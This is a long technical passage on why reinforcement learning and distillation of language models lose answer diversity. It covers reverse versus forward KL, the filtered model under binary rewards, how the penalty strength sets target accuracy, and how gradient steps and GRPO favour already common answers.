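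A model can closely match the target on each token and still lose much of the target's probability over whole outputs. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over complete texts is the sum of their token-by-token divergences, averaged over texts from whichever model comes first in the formula. A small divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. By the −log s formula, that is enough reverse KL for a model to have dropped 99.3% of the target's probability.

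Still, a model may need very little flexibility to keep two kinds of answer. A few early tokens can determine which of two methods it uses to solve a problem, and a model that can carry out both only has to split its probability at that point. In the 1-or-2 task of the previous section, the model had to divide its probability between two numbers it could easily print, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain its collapse. Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation when a model has to match a teacher over thousands of long and varied texts, or when it can learn only one of the methods well.

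### The penalty and the distance to the target

In the claim "reverse KL causes collapse", "reverse KL" can mean either the penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), or the distance to the target, KL(π‖π*), and the arguments for the two versions are different.

If every output earned the same reward, the target would be the reference model itself, so the penalty alone has no narrow optimum. But it does little to stop the reward from narrowing the policy. By the −log s formula, a policy that keeps only a tenth of the reference model's probability incurs a penalty of 2.3β, which is 0.23 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.0023 at β = 0.001.

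*The Choice of Divergence*, discussed in the first section, identifies reverse KL in this role as the cause. Some developers have responded by reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref‖π), and GX-Chen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wang and others that did so specifically to encourage mass-covering. A forward-KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to anything the reference model can produce. However, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing reward with this penalty is not, in general, the same as minimizing a forward KL to any fixed target, so the textbook account of forward-KL fitting doesn't automatically apply.

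Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Generative Policies*, use KL divergence both to define a target policy and to fit a model to it. They study reinforcement learning from recorded actions, without trying new ones in the environment. A reverse-KL penalty toward the policy that made the recordings defines a target of the familiar exponential form, and a model can be fitted to this target in either direction. In the reverse direction, the model samples its own actions and maximizes the penalized reward. In the forward direction, it imitates the recorded actions, each with a weight that grows exponentially with how much better it was than average. The penalty that defines the target is a reverse KL in both cases. Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization*, likewise treats standard policy training as a reverse-KL fit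 to an optimal policy and notes that imitation learning corresponds to the forward direction.

Several papers use "mode-seeking" to describe the distance from a student model to a teacher. *DRIFT* (2026) warns that reverse KL raises the risk of premature mode collapse. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) says only that reverse KL may concentrate too much on some of the teacher's modes, especially when the teacher is uncertain. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) cites Minka for the claim that reverse KL encourages a student to concentrate on a single mode. It mentions limited capacity only when describing the overly diffuse students that forward KL can produce, but Minka's single-mode result also depends on limited capacity. In all three papers, the KL divergence measures how far a student is from the distribution it should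 copy, so their warnings do not apply to the KL penalty in RLHF.

### Evidence from distillation

Distillation trains a student, usually a smaller model, to reproduce a teacher's next-token probabilities. Because those probabilities are available, researchers can switch the direction of the KL divergence while keeping the teacher as the target.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argued that the textbook contrast does not apply to distilling language models. It assumes continuous distributions and a student with a single peak, while a language model's outputs are discrete and can have many peaks. Minka's two-variable example is also discrete, so the number of peaks must be the important difference. They proved that for a softmax student with freely adjustable scores, the gradient in either direction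 is zero only when the student equals the teacher. In toy simulations, students trained in either direction matched the teacher after 200 epochs (passes through the data), whatever the shape of the teacher's distribution.

Real distillation runs are much shorter. Wu and colleagues trained their students for 10 or 20 epochs and found that forward KL first fits the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, while reverse KL first fits those to which it gives low probability. *ToDi*, by Jung, Yoon and colleagues, helps explain this by showing that forward KL mainly raises the student's probability for tokens it underestimates, while reverse KL mainly lowers it for tokens it overestimates. So when reverse KL fits the low-probability tokens, it is largely removing excess probability from them.

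Reverse KL produces only a small gradient on a rare token that the student already underestimates. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 50% each and the student gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. The forward-KL gradient on the rarer token's score is 0.499, while the reverse-KL gradient is about 0.007, roughly 70 times smaller. Both objectives have the same optimum, but a short training run with reverse KL may never get near it.

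In Wu and colleagues' tests with real models, neither direction consistently scored higher. They used ROUGE-L to measure each answer's overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. For a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 student, forward KL led by 0.8 points on one test set, and reverse KL led by 1.3 and 0.1 points on two others. For a 1.1-billion-parameter student, reverse KL led on all three by 0.8 to 1.7 points. But a model could match reference answers equally well with a wide or a narrow range of answers, so these scores don't show whether reverse KL is mode-seeking.

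Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) measured diversity and confidence more directly in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*. They objected that Wu and colleagues' equivalence holds only if the student has enough capacity and training reaches the global optimum. On the same kind of instruction data, their reverse-KL student had an average confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the forward-KL student, and was more confident than its teacher. It also scored lower on Distinct-2, a measure of how rarely a model repeats two-word sequences (0.600, compared with 0.755 for the forward-KL student). A second diversity measure, based on the overlap between generated answers, was nearly the same for both students (−0.34 and −0.35).

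Luong and colleagues trace the overconfidence to a term in the gradient. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 60%, 10% and 30%. The student's probability for the first token is already correct, so forward KL doesn't change that token's score. Reverse KL pushes the score up, because moving probability to the first token reduces the loss from the errors in the other two. The push disappears if the student corrects those errors, but a student without the capacity to do so can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. This is the flexibility condition applied to a single next-token distribution.

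*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared the two directions using a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters and a student with 546 million. The student trained with forward KL had a cross-entropy of 2.42 nats on real text, compared with 2.70 for reverse KL. The paper recommends forward KL on this basis. However, cross-entropy on real text is a forward-KL measure, since it heavily penalizes a model that gives too little probability to text that occurs. The test therefore favors forward KL, and the result is only weak evidence of which student would write better answers.

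The direction of the KL divergence is often tied to which model generates the training text. Over whole texts, reverse KL requires samples from the student, and forward KL requires samples from the teacher. Either the direction or the source of the text could affect diversity. Zucchet and Linderman separated the two by computing a divergence at each token and choosing the source independently. They distilled three Qwen3 teachers into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems, and tried all four combinations of direction and source.

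For every teacher and both sources of text, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, an effect a third to half as large as that of the choice of divergence. Each curve comes from a single training run, but the consistent pattern is good evidence that minimizing reverse KL to the target narrows real students' distributions, at least over an ordinary run. As in reward training, though, lower entropy alone doesn't show whether the students lost whole kinds of solution.

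The forward-KL rule also holds for large models. Pretraining, like supervised fine-tuning, is a forward-KL fit to the distribution that produced the text, so a fully trained model's entropy should equal its loss on its training data. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and found that the two agreed closely at every size. They infer that pretrained models err by giving probability to text outside the data, rather than by being overconfident. If so, the reference model in reward training starts out giving probability to text it should not produce, and part of the narrowing that follows may be the removal of that text.

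Reverse KL did the most harm when the target moved with the student. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra information about how to solve the task, which already makes its answers less varied. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on chemistry questions, with a teacher that slowly followed the student. Under reverse KL, the student's entropy collapsed because each loss of entropy carried over to the next teacher, which then gave the student a narrower target. A mixture of the two directions avoided this. Other self-distillation work also avoided it, sometimes without reporting it. Zucchet and Linderman note that a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and others reports using reverse KL, while its code uses forward KL.

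## When every correct answer earns the same reward

In distillation, the teacher supplies a target distribution, whereas training with verifiable rewards supplies only a 1 or a 0 for each answer. A policy's expected reward is therefore the probability that it answers correctly.

Suppose a problem has three correct answers. A policy that always gives the first one scores 1, and so does a policy that gives each of them a third of the time. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that every distribution over correct answers is optimal, so once a policy makes no mistakes, the reward does not favor one mix over another. The reward therefore allows a policy to give only one answer, but *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) cautions that this does not imply every training method ends up with such a policy.

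### The filtered model

A KL penalty breaks the tie by favoring the fully correct policy closest to the reference model. That policy is the filtered model, F, which is the reference model restricted to correct outputs with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference model answers correctly with probability A, the filtered model gives each correct output y probability π_ref(y)/A and wrong outputs zero. For example, if the reference model gives the three correct answers 30%, 15% and 5%, then A is 0.5 and the filtered model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%.

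Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) call this the gold model in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. Anyone with the checker can sample from it by drawing answers from the reference model until one passes, which takes 1/A attempts on average. Getting a network to sample from the same distribution in one attempt is harder.

The proof that F is the closest fully correct distribution is short. Let q be any distribution over correct outputs. On those outputs π_ref(y) = A · F(y), so log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) equals log(q(y)/F(y)) + log(1/A). Averaging over q gives

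KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖F) + log(1/A)

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q‖F) is zero only when q is F. In the example, the filtered model has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference model, a policy that splits evenly among the three answers has 0.93, and a policy that always gives the most common answer has 1.20.

The equation also helps developers interpret the KL divergence they log during training. If a policy is almost always correct on a prompt, any KL above log(1/A) measures how far it has moved from the filtered model. In the last case above, the excess is 0.51 nats. But a large excess doesn't prove that the policy has lost useful solutions, because changes in wording also contribute to it.

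The filtered model keeps the reference model's imbalances. Lochab and colleagues argue for an even split instead, partly because it is more robust. If some change made one of the three answers unusable, the filtered model could lose 60% of its probability, but an even split would lose only a third. They also state that the even split is the exact optimum for reward plus a small enough entropy bonus, but this is true only in the limit as the bonus goes to zero. *The Illusion of Diversity* points out that for any positive bonus, the optimum also gives wrong answers some probability.

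### From β to an intended accuracy

With a 0-or-1 reward, the target formula multiplies the weight of every correct output by exp(1/β) and leaves the weights of wrong outputs alone. By the ratio rule, correct outputs keep their proportions. Only the split between correct and wrong changes. If μ is the total probability that the target gives to correct outputs, then

μ/(1−μ) = [A/(1−A)] · exp(1/β)

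and taking logarithms gives

1/β = log(μ/(1−μ)) + log((1−A)/A)

As β goes to 0, μ goes to 1 and the target approaches the filtered model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* using total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here that share is 1 − μ. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, added that the forward KL, KL(F‖π*), equals −log μ and so also goes to zero.

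The reverse KL, KL(π*‖F), is infinite at every β above 0, because the target still gives wrong outputs some probability and the filtered model gives them none. The same is true of any ordinary language model, however rarely it is wrong, since a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with three policies that are wrong 34%, 10% and 10% of the time. Reverse KL can't rank them, because it is infinite for all three. A developer therefore can't replace the target with the filtered model in the standard objective, and methods that train toward the filtered model directly use other divergences.

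The formula for β also shows how much the effect of a given penalty depends on the starting accuracy. This table gives the target's accuracy, μ, for three starting accuracies.

| Starting accuracy, A | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 23% | 76% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 73% | 97% | 99.995% |

To aim for 90% accuracy, a developer needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. If it starts at 90%, no finite β is right, because the model is already at the target. Dymetman concludes that an experiment that uses one β for several starting models mixes up the strength of each model with its target accuracy. Fixing the target accuracy μ instead would separate the two. The developer would estimate the reference model's accuracy A from a batch of its answers and then calculate β.

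The same problem arises within a single training run, because A differs from prompt to prompt. At β = 0.3, the policy that maximizes the objective is almost always right on a problem that the reference model solves half the time, but rarely right on one that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts. Using the average accuracy in the formula would hide this difference.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that the same β can work much better on one task than on another. With β = 0.3, a small Qwen model reached a pass@8 of 82.5% on a task called PantryPlan but only 20.7% on another called MathIR. The model was capable of much better on MathIR, where a method that replays stored correct solutions reached 81.6%. A much lower starting accuracy on MathIR would produce this kind of gap, though a slower start to training could also contribute. On PantryPlan,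 the penalized model's diversity score was 0.93, compared with 0.91 before training, roughly as expected from a target that keeps the reference model's proportions.

At the weakest penalties in common use, differences in A hardly affect the target. With β = 0.001, the odds of a correct answer increase by a factor of e^1000, or about 10^434, so the target is practically the filtered model for any problem that the reference model has a realistic chance of solving. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore barely changes the target. If the trained model's diversity changes a lot between those settings, the cause must involve the model's limits or the course of training.

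The target cannot cause a fall in pass@k on the training problems either. Since μ is always above A, the target does at least as well as the reference model on each of these problems at every k, so a trained model that does worse has not reached the target. On new problems, such as those in Yang's tests, the fall could also come from how training on some problems affects a model's answers to others.

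### Why a limited model might choose one answer

Dymetman offers an explanation of collapse for when the network cannot represent the filtered model, which statisticians call misspecification. If a policy answers correctly with probability m, its score is m − β · KL(π‖π_ref). A more accurate policy therefore scores higher than a less accurate one whenever β is less than the gap in accuracy divided by the gap in KL. This holds for a small enough β, however far the more accurate policy is from the reference model.

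Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. A broad policy is correct 93% of the time and divides probability among the correct answers in the same proportions as the filtered model. A narrow policy is correct 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22, respectively. The narrow policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064, although 54% of its probability would have to move to match the filtered model, compared with 7% for the broad policy. Kruszewski and colleagues describe the same pressure in terms of gradients. As β shrinks, the gradient toward accuracy overwhelms everything else, even though the target itself is diverse.

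The outcome then depends on which accurate policies a network can represent. A policy that always gives the same answer is easy to represent because the network only has to learn one token at each position. The filtered model is harder because the network has to account for how likely each token is to lead to a correct answer. The filtered model's probability for a token is the reference model's probability multiplied by the chance of finishing correctly after that token, divided by the chance before it.

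Even a simple checker can require a model to change how it begins its texts. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the checker rejects any text that contains the word "bad". Half of the reference model's texts begin with "Yesterday", and 90% of those use the word. The other half begin with "Today" and never use it. The filtered model begins only 9% of its texts with "Yesterday", because the checker rejects most texts that begin that way. Blocking "bad" whenever it was about to appear would also ensure that every text passes, but half of the texts would still begin with "Yesterday".

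In some cases, no practical network can do the necessary looking ahead. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) showed that for some sets of strings, a computer can quickly check whether a string belongs to the set, but no standard autoregressive model of reasonable size can give positive probability to exactly the strings in it. The number of parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the string length. The result assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory that is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

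Kim and colleagues adapted the argument to filtered models, assuming only P ≠ NP. Their reference model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the checker accepts the text if the solution works, so the filtered model never writes a puzzle that has no solution. A fast network that matched the filtered model would therefore reveal which puzzles are solvable, which no fast algorithm can do in general if P ≠ NP. These theorems prove that some filtered models are unreachable, but they don't show that this is true for ordinary mathematics problems.

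The comparison of scores is also proved, but the conclusion that a small β leads to collapse is not. Dymetman calls it a "qualitative prediction", based on how easy it is to memorize one answer and how hard it is to match the filtered model. The argument has an obvious gap. A network may be able to memorize several correct answers without making more mistakes. If it divides its probability between them in the reference model's proportions, it will have a smaller KL divergence, and so a higher score at every β, than a policy that gives only one of those answers. Misspecification therefore leads to a single answer only if using more answers reduces accuracy.

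### A model that sees only the previous token

Dymetman tested the prediction on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. An output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The 9 sequences whose first and last tokens match are correct. The reference model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones. Its probabilities are randomly generated and mildly uneven, and its output is correct about 35% of the time. The policy in training conditions only on the previous token. It chooses the third token without access to the first, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model.

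Training used 8,000 steps of gradient ascent at each β. Dymetman computed every average and gradient over all 27 sequences, so the results contain no sampling noise.

| 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000: 97%, 020: 1.7%, 010: 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
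| 100 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

With a very strong penalty, the policy's entropy was about 3.1 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. As the penalty weakened, accuracy rose to nearly 100% and entropy fell below the filtered model's value, to 0.04. At 1/β = 5, the policy concentrated on the three sequences that it could get right by copying the previous token. By 1/β = 10, one sequence had 97% of the probability. The six correct sequences that don't consist of one repeated token have about 49% of the filtered model's probability, but they had almost none of the policy's.

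The same kind of limited model can get much closer to the filtered model than the trained policy does. At the weakest penalties, the total variation distance between the trained policy and the filtered model was about 0.67, and a direct search found a policy with a distance of 0.37. The forward KL from the filtered model was about 6.3 nats for the trained policy and 1.0 for the policy that minimizes it. Dymetman takes this as evidence that the gap comes from the objective rather than the limits of the model. But the policy that minimizes forward KL is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model, so coverage and accuracy do conflict for a model this limited.

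The conflict explains only part of the collapse. To be correct every time, the policy must be able to infer the first token from the second, so each second token can follow only one first token. A fully correct policy can therefore use at most three sequences. This limit explains the fall from nine sequences to three and fits Dymetman's argument well.

The model's limits do not explain the fall from three sequences to one. A policy that uses 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions is just as accurate as one that uses only 000, and it is closer to the reference model. The three sequences have about 51% of the filtered model's probability, and 000 alone has about a third, so the three-sequence policy scores higher by about 0.4β at every β. The model can represent this policy as closely as one likes, but gradient ascent stopped at a worse one. At β = 0.01, the difference in score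 is only about 0.004, so recovering the missing sequences would barely improve the objective.

Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight randomly generated reference models, whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 42%. At 1/β = 50, the policies were correct 99.6% of the time on average, with a mean total variation distance of 0.70 from the filtered model and a mean entropy of 0.23 (standard deviation 0.27). A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one sequence has an entropy close to zero, so at least one of the eight probably still gave a second sequence substantial probability.

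### Collapse when the model can match the target

Dymetman also removed the restriction, letting the policy see both earlier tokens when choosing the third. This policy can represent the filtered model and every intermediate target, so it is not misspecified. Gradient training from the reference model still collapsed at small β. Dymetman attributes this to the steep early gain from accuracy, which pushes the policy toward a single answer before it can get near the filtered model. The penalty favors a return to the other correct sequences, but by then the policy rarely produces them, and reverse KL produces only a small gradient on such rare outputs.

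The collapse was substantially reduced by a warm start, which meant training first with a moderate β and then continuing from that policy with a small one. The first stage raises accuracy while the penalty is still strong enough to keep several correct sequences in use. When β falls, there is less accuracy left to gain, and the policy is already close to its new target. The final objective is the same with or without the warm start, so the difference in results must come from the path training took. Sampling noise cannot explain the collapse, because these runs used exact gradients.

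## Why gradient steps favor answers that are already common

Even without sampling noise, gradient training can miss a target the network could match, as happened with Dymetman's unrestricted model. Real runs also tend to stop well before an optimum. The range of answers a trained model gives therefore depends on which probabilities training raises first, and ordinary gradient steps raise the probabilities of common correct answers faster than those of rare ones.

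### Two correct answers that earn the same reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. B and C are correct, and the third is wrong. The policy has one adjustable score, or logit, z for each answer, and its softmax probabilities are π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and there is no penalty, the expected reward is the accuracy, m = π_B + π_C. Its gradient is

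∂m/∂z_i = π_i (r_i − m)

The term in parentheses is the advantage, the difference between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward. B and C have the same advantage, 1 − m, but the gradient multiplies it by each answer's own probability. Under gradient ascent with very small steps, the ratio of the two therefore changes at the rate

d/dt log(π_B/π_C) = (π_B − π_C)(1 − m)

If correct answer B is more common than correct answer C and the policy still makes mistakes, gradient steps increase B's lead. Raising a correct answer's logit takes probability from the wrong answer in proportion to how common the correct answer already is, so raising B's logit reduces errors faster than raising C's.

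We can follow the ratio of B to C through a whole run by writing w_i = exp(z_i), where z_i is the logit of answer i. Both 1/w_B and 1/w_C fall at the rate (1 − m)/Σw, where m is the accuracy, so the difference 1/w_C − 1/w_B stays constant. Suppose the policy starts with 20% on B, 10% on C and 70% on the wrong answer, and set the starting w's equal to these probabilities. The difference is then 10 − 5 = 5, and the ratio of B to C is always 1 + 5w_B. The sum of the logits also stays constant, so w_B also determines the accuracy.

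| Accuracy | B | C | B:C | C if B:C had stayed at 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2:1 | 10% |
| 77% | 60% | 17% | 3.5:1 | 26% |
| 93% | 80% | 13% | 6:1 | 31% |
| 98% | 90% | 8% | 11:1 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2% | 43:1 | 33% |

C is always correct, but it ends up rarer than it was before training. The effect is stronger when there are many wrong answers. If seven wrong answers each started at 10%, the ratio of B to C would reach 26 to 1 at 93% accuracy. The effect is weaker when the policy starts out accurate. Starting from 60% B, 30% C and 10% wrong, the ratio is only about 3 to 1 at 98% accuracy, which may help to explain why Dymetman's warm start preserved more answers. The ratio also grows more slowly as mistakes become rare, roughly with the square root of training time late in the example.

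This effect depends on the type of gradient step as well as the reward. The natural gradient measures a step's size by how much it changes the distribution, rather than the logits. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives both update rules for a policy with a separate logit for each choice in each context. An ordinary gradient step changes a logit by ηπA, where η is the learning rate, π is the choice's probability and A is the advantage. A natural gradient step changes it by ηA, so the logits of B and C rise by the same amount and their probabilities stay at 2 to 1.

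*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that expected reward approaches its maximum if each round exactly solves the KL-penalized objective with the previous policy as the reference model. As Zhang and Zhang also showed, many such rounds are equivalent to one round with a weaker penalty, so the policy preserves the proportions of the correct answers as it approaches the filtered model. Cui and colleagues note that developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it takes too long to compute.

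A language model assigns a logit to each possible next token, not to each complete answer, and shared weights produce all the logits. If one early token determines which method the model uses, the same formula describes that choice, with each method's chance of success in place of its reward. Shared weights can strengthen or weaken the effect, so the numbers in the table illustrate it rather than predict its size in a real network.

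### What sampling and group comparison add

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. When it reinforces one of them, the softmax lowers the probability of every other answer, including correct ones that weren't sampled. If C has a probability of 10%, a group of eight samples has a 43% chance of not including it. If C has a probability of 1%, that chance is 92%.

The sampled updates equal the exact gradient on average, but chance differences do not cancel out over a run. Suppose B and C both start at 15%. The exact gradient would keep them equal, but in about three-quarters of groups of eight, one appears more often than the other, and the update puts it ahead. The factor (π_B − π_C) is then no longer zero, and later steps tend to widen the gap. This could explain why, in the 1-or-2 task, most of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs ended on the number that was already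 more likely, but some ended on the other.

If the update uses the raw reward, sampling noise still changes the policy after it stops making mistakes. Every sampled answer gets a reward of 1 and training reinforces it, so the split between B and C follows a random walk. Given enough steps, nearly all the probability ends up on one of them.

GRPO removes this last effect by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. In a mixed group, B and C receive the same advantage per sample, but B usually appears more often, so it contributes more to the update in total.

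For a policy with separate logits, group comparison multiplies the expected change in every logit by the same factor. This changes how fast the policy learns on average, but not the ratio of B to C it has when it reaches a given accuracy. At 98% accuracy, dividing by the standard deviation makes the expected steps about three times as large in groups of eight and about seven times as large in very large groups. GRPO therefore keeps sharpening the policy on nearly solved problems for longer than it would if it only subtracted the group's mean reward.

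Qu and colleagues show that other common methods differ mainly in this scaling. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the average reward, while MaxRL also divides by it and so gives more weight to hard problems. Neither change would help the rarer of two correct answers to the same problem.

### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the same growth rate in a more general form, π_i A_i − π_j A_j for any two outcomes i and j. It concludes that collapse is inevitable, whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty a developer adds. The equation does not support a conclusion this strong, because a penalty changes the advantages, and the best policy under a KL penalty keeps B and C in their reference proportions. In practice, though, the penalty has little effect on C once C is rare. The paper's claim that the ratio grows exponentially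 also fails for equally rewarded answers, because their shared advantage shrinks as accuracy rises.

The proposed correction is to divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, treating that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. This cancels the factor π, and each logit then changes at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − π_i Σ r_k

The changes stop when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the three-answer example, B and C each end up with 50%, whatever their starting ratio. The same update minimizes the forward KL from this reward-proportional distribution to the policy, which explains why it favors coverage.

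A reward-proportional policy is not always desirable. A hundred mediocre outcomes with a reward of 0.1 each would together receive ten times the probability of a single outcome with a reward of 1. The correction therefore suits problems where a checker gives bad answers no reward.

IPS-GRPO estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group and sets a minimum on that estimate to prevent extreme weights. One experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Ordinary GRPO found both early in training but later went almost exclusively to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO kept visiting both, although it used only a few of the paths to each.

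The paper also reports how many valid answers language models could produce after training on HypoSpace, a set of tasks with a complete list of valid answers. Models trained with GRPO found 16% of valid causal graphs, 32% of valid three-dimensional structures and 10% of valid Boolean programs. Models trained with IPS-GRPO found 44%, 90% and 61%. In a drug-discovery task with 10,000 reward evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules and the standard method found 5,695. With a stricter threshold, the counts were 1,580 and 418.

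The gains on HypoSpace are large, but they depend on the settings. On the causal task, with the minimum frequency fixed at 0.2, the share of valid graphs was 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64. The paper attributes such differences to a trade-off between noisy estimates and biased ones, but that trade-off would not obviously make the share lowest for groups of 32.

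The method also needs a rule for deciding when two texts have the same outcome. If every text counts as a separate outcome, each has a frequency of 1/G in a group of G texts, and GRPO's scaling cancels the correction. If the outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem with only one correct answer, all the correct samples receive the same increase, which the scaling also cancels. To preserve different ways of solving such a problem, a developer would first have to identify them.

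### Entropy and accuracy during training

If training favors what is already common, entropy should fall as accuracy rises. Cui and colleagues measured both in 11 models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, trained without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Within each run, the two followed the curve

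R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to that model and dataset. Since exp(H) is roughly the effective number of choices per token, accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls. At zero entropy, the curve predicts a ceiling of b − a.

Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off often fit a simple curve, so the fit alone is weak evidence that one causes the other. More impressively, curves fitted to the first 36 steps for the Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

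Cui and colleagues' explanation uses the softmax update above. To a first approximation, one step changes the entropy by −η times the covariance between log π and πA. Entropy falls if high-advantage choices are already common, and it can rise if they are rare. In the three-answer example, where the wrong answer starts out most common, entropy rises from 0.80 to about 1.02 nats, then falls to 0.37 at 98% accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, the measured covariance stayed positive throughout training and followed the same pattern as the fall in entropy. It was larger on easier problems, where the model's high-probability answers were more often right.

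The covariance was concentrated in a very small share of tokens. At the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues applied a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance, which kept entropy more than ten times as high as in ordinary training. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

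A model can gain accuracy without losing entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with an entropy bonus that switches on whenever entropy falls below its value before training. The entropy of their 7-billion-parameter model stayed near that value, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition kept rising and ended higher than with ordinary GRPO. Cui and colleagues had found no benefit from a fixed entropy bonus, which had little effect when small and made entropy explode when large.

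Jin and colleagues also found that the relation between entropy and accuracy depends on the test. The rank correlation was −0.89 for programming problems, 0.42 for AIME 2024, 0.09 for MATH500 and 0.63 for an instruction-following test. If accuracy gains always came with lower entropy, all four would be strongly negative. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that the relation also changes during training. Early gains came with falling entropy in incorrect answers, while later gains came from reinforcing uncertain tokens in texts that were otherwise predictable to the model. Cui and colleagues had warned that their curve might not be universal, but it still describes runs without entropy control well.

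Part of the decline comes from GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can rise. GRPO usually stops reinforcing a token once its probability is 20% higher than when the model generated the batch. A token that starts at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token that starts at 90% never reaches it, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 28%, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. More updates on each batch made entropy fall faster under the ordinary limit and rise faster under the higher one.

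### Concentration on one strategy

Long solutions almost never repeat word for word, so a theory of competing answers has to group them. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* groups texts by how training on one affects the others. U_i is the gradient of text i's log probability with respect to the network's weights. A small step of size η that reinforces text j with advantage A_j changes the log probability of text i by about ηA_j K_ij, where K_ij is the dot product of U_i and U_j. Two texts are neighbors if K_ij is positive and their K values with all the other sampled texts are nearly the same. A strategy is a set of texts that share exactly the same neighbors.

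These strategies roughly correspond to what a reader would call methods. In the paper, another language model labeled the methods in correct solutions to MATH-500 problems. Pairs of solutions that used the same method mostly reinforced each other, while pairs that used different methods had little effect on each other or competed.

Theorem 1 of the paper, which covers GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, states that after a short initial period, one strategy for a given question very likely holds nearly all the probability and keeps it until about step 1/η. The proof assigns each strategy a "fitness" that adds up the effects of updates on all the training problems. A correct but specialized method can lose probability because training on other problems favors a more general one. The three-answer example leaves out this competition.

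Real training meets only some of the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the learning rate η to be far below the clipping limit, and 1/η to be well above the length of an answer and well below the cube of that length. With the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Cui and colleagues used and answers of 4,000 tokens, 1/η is 2 million and the cube is 64 billion, so the second condition holds. But the proof estimates the initial period as 1/η divided by the square of the length, times an unknown constant. Without the constant, this is an eighth of a step, so the theorem cannot be used to predict when concentration will occur. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most real runs use the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight. It also assumes that the model generates new answers after every update, whereas Cui and colleagues made eight updates per batch in their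 main comparison.

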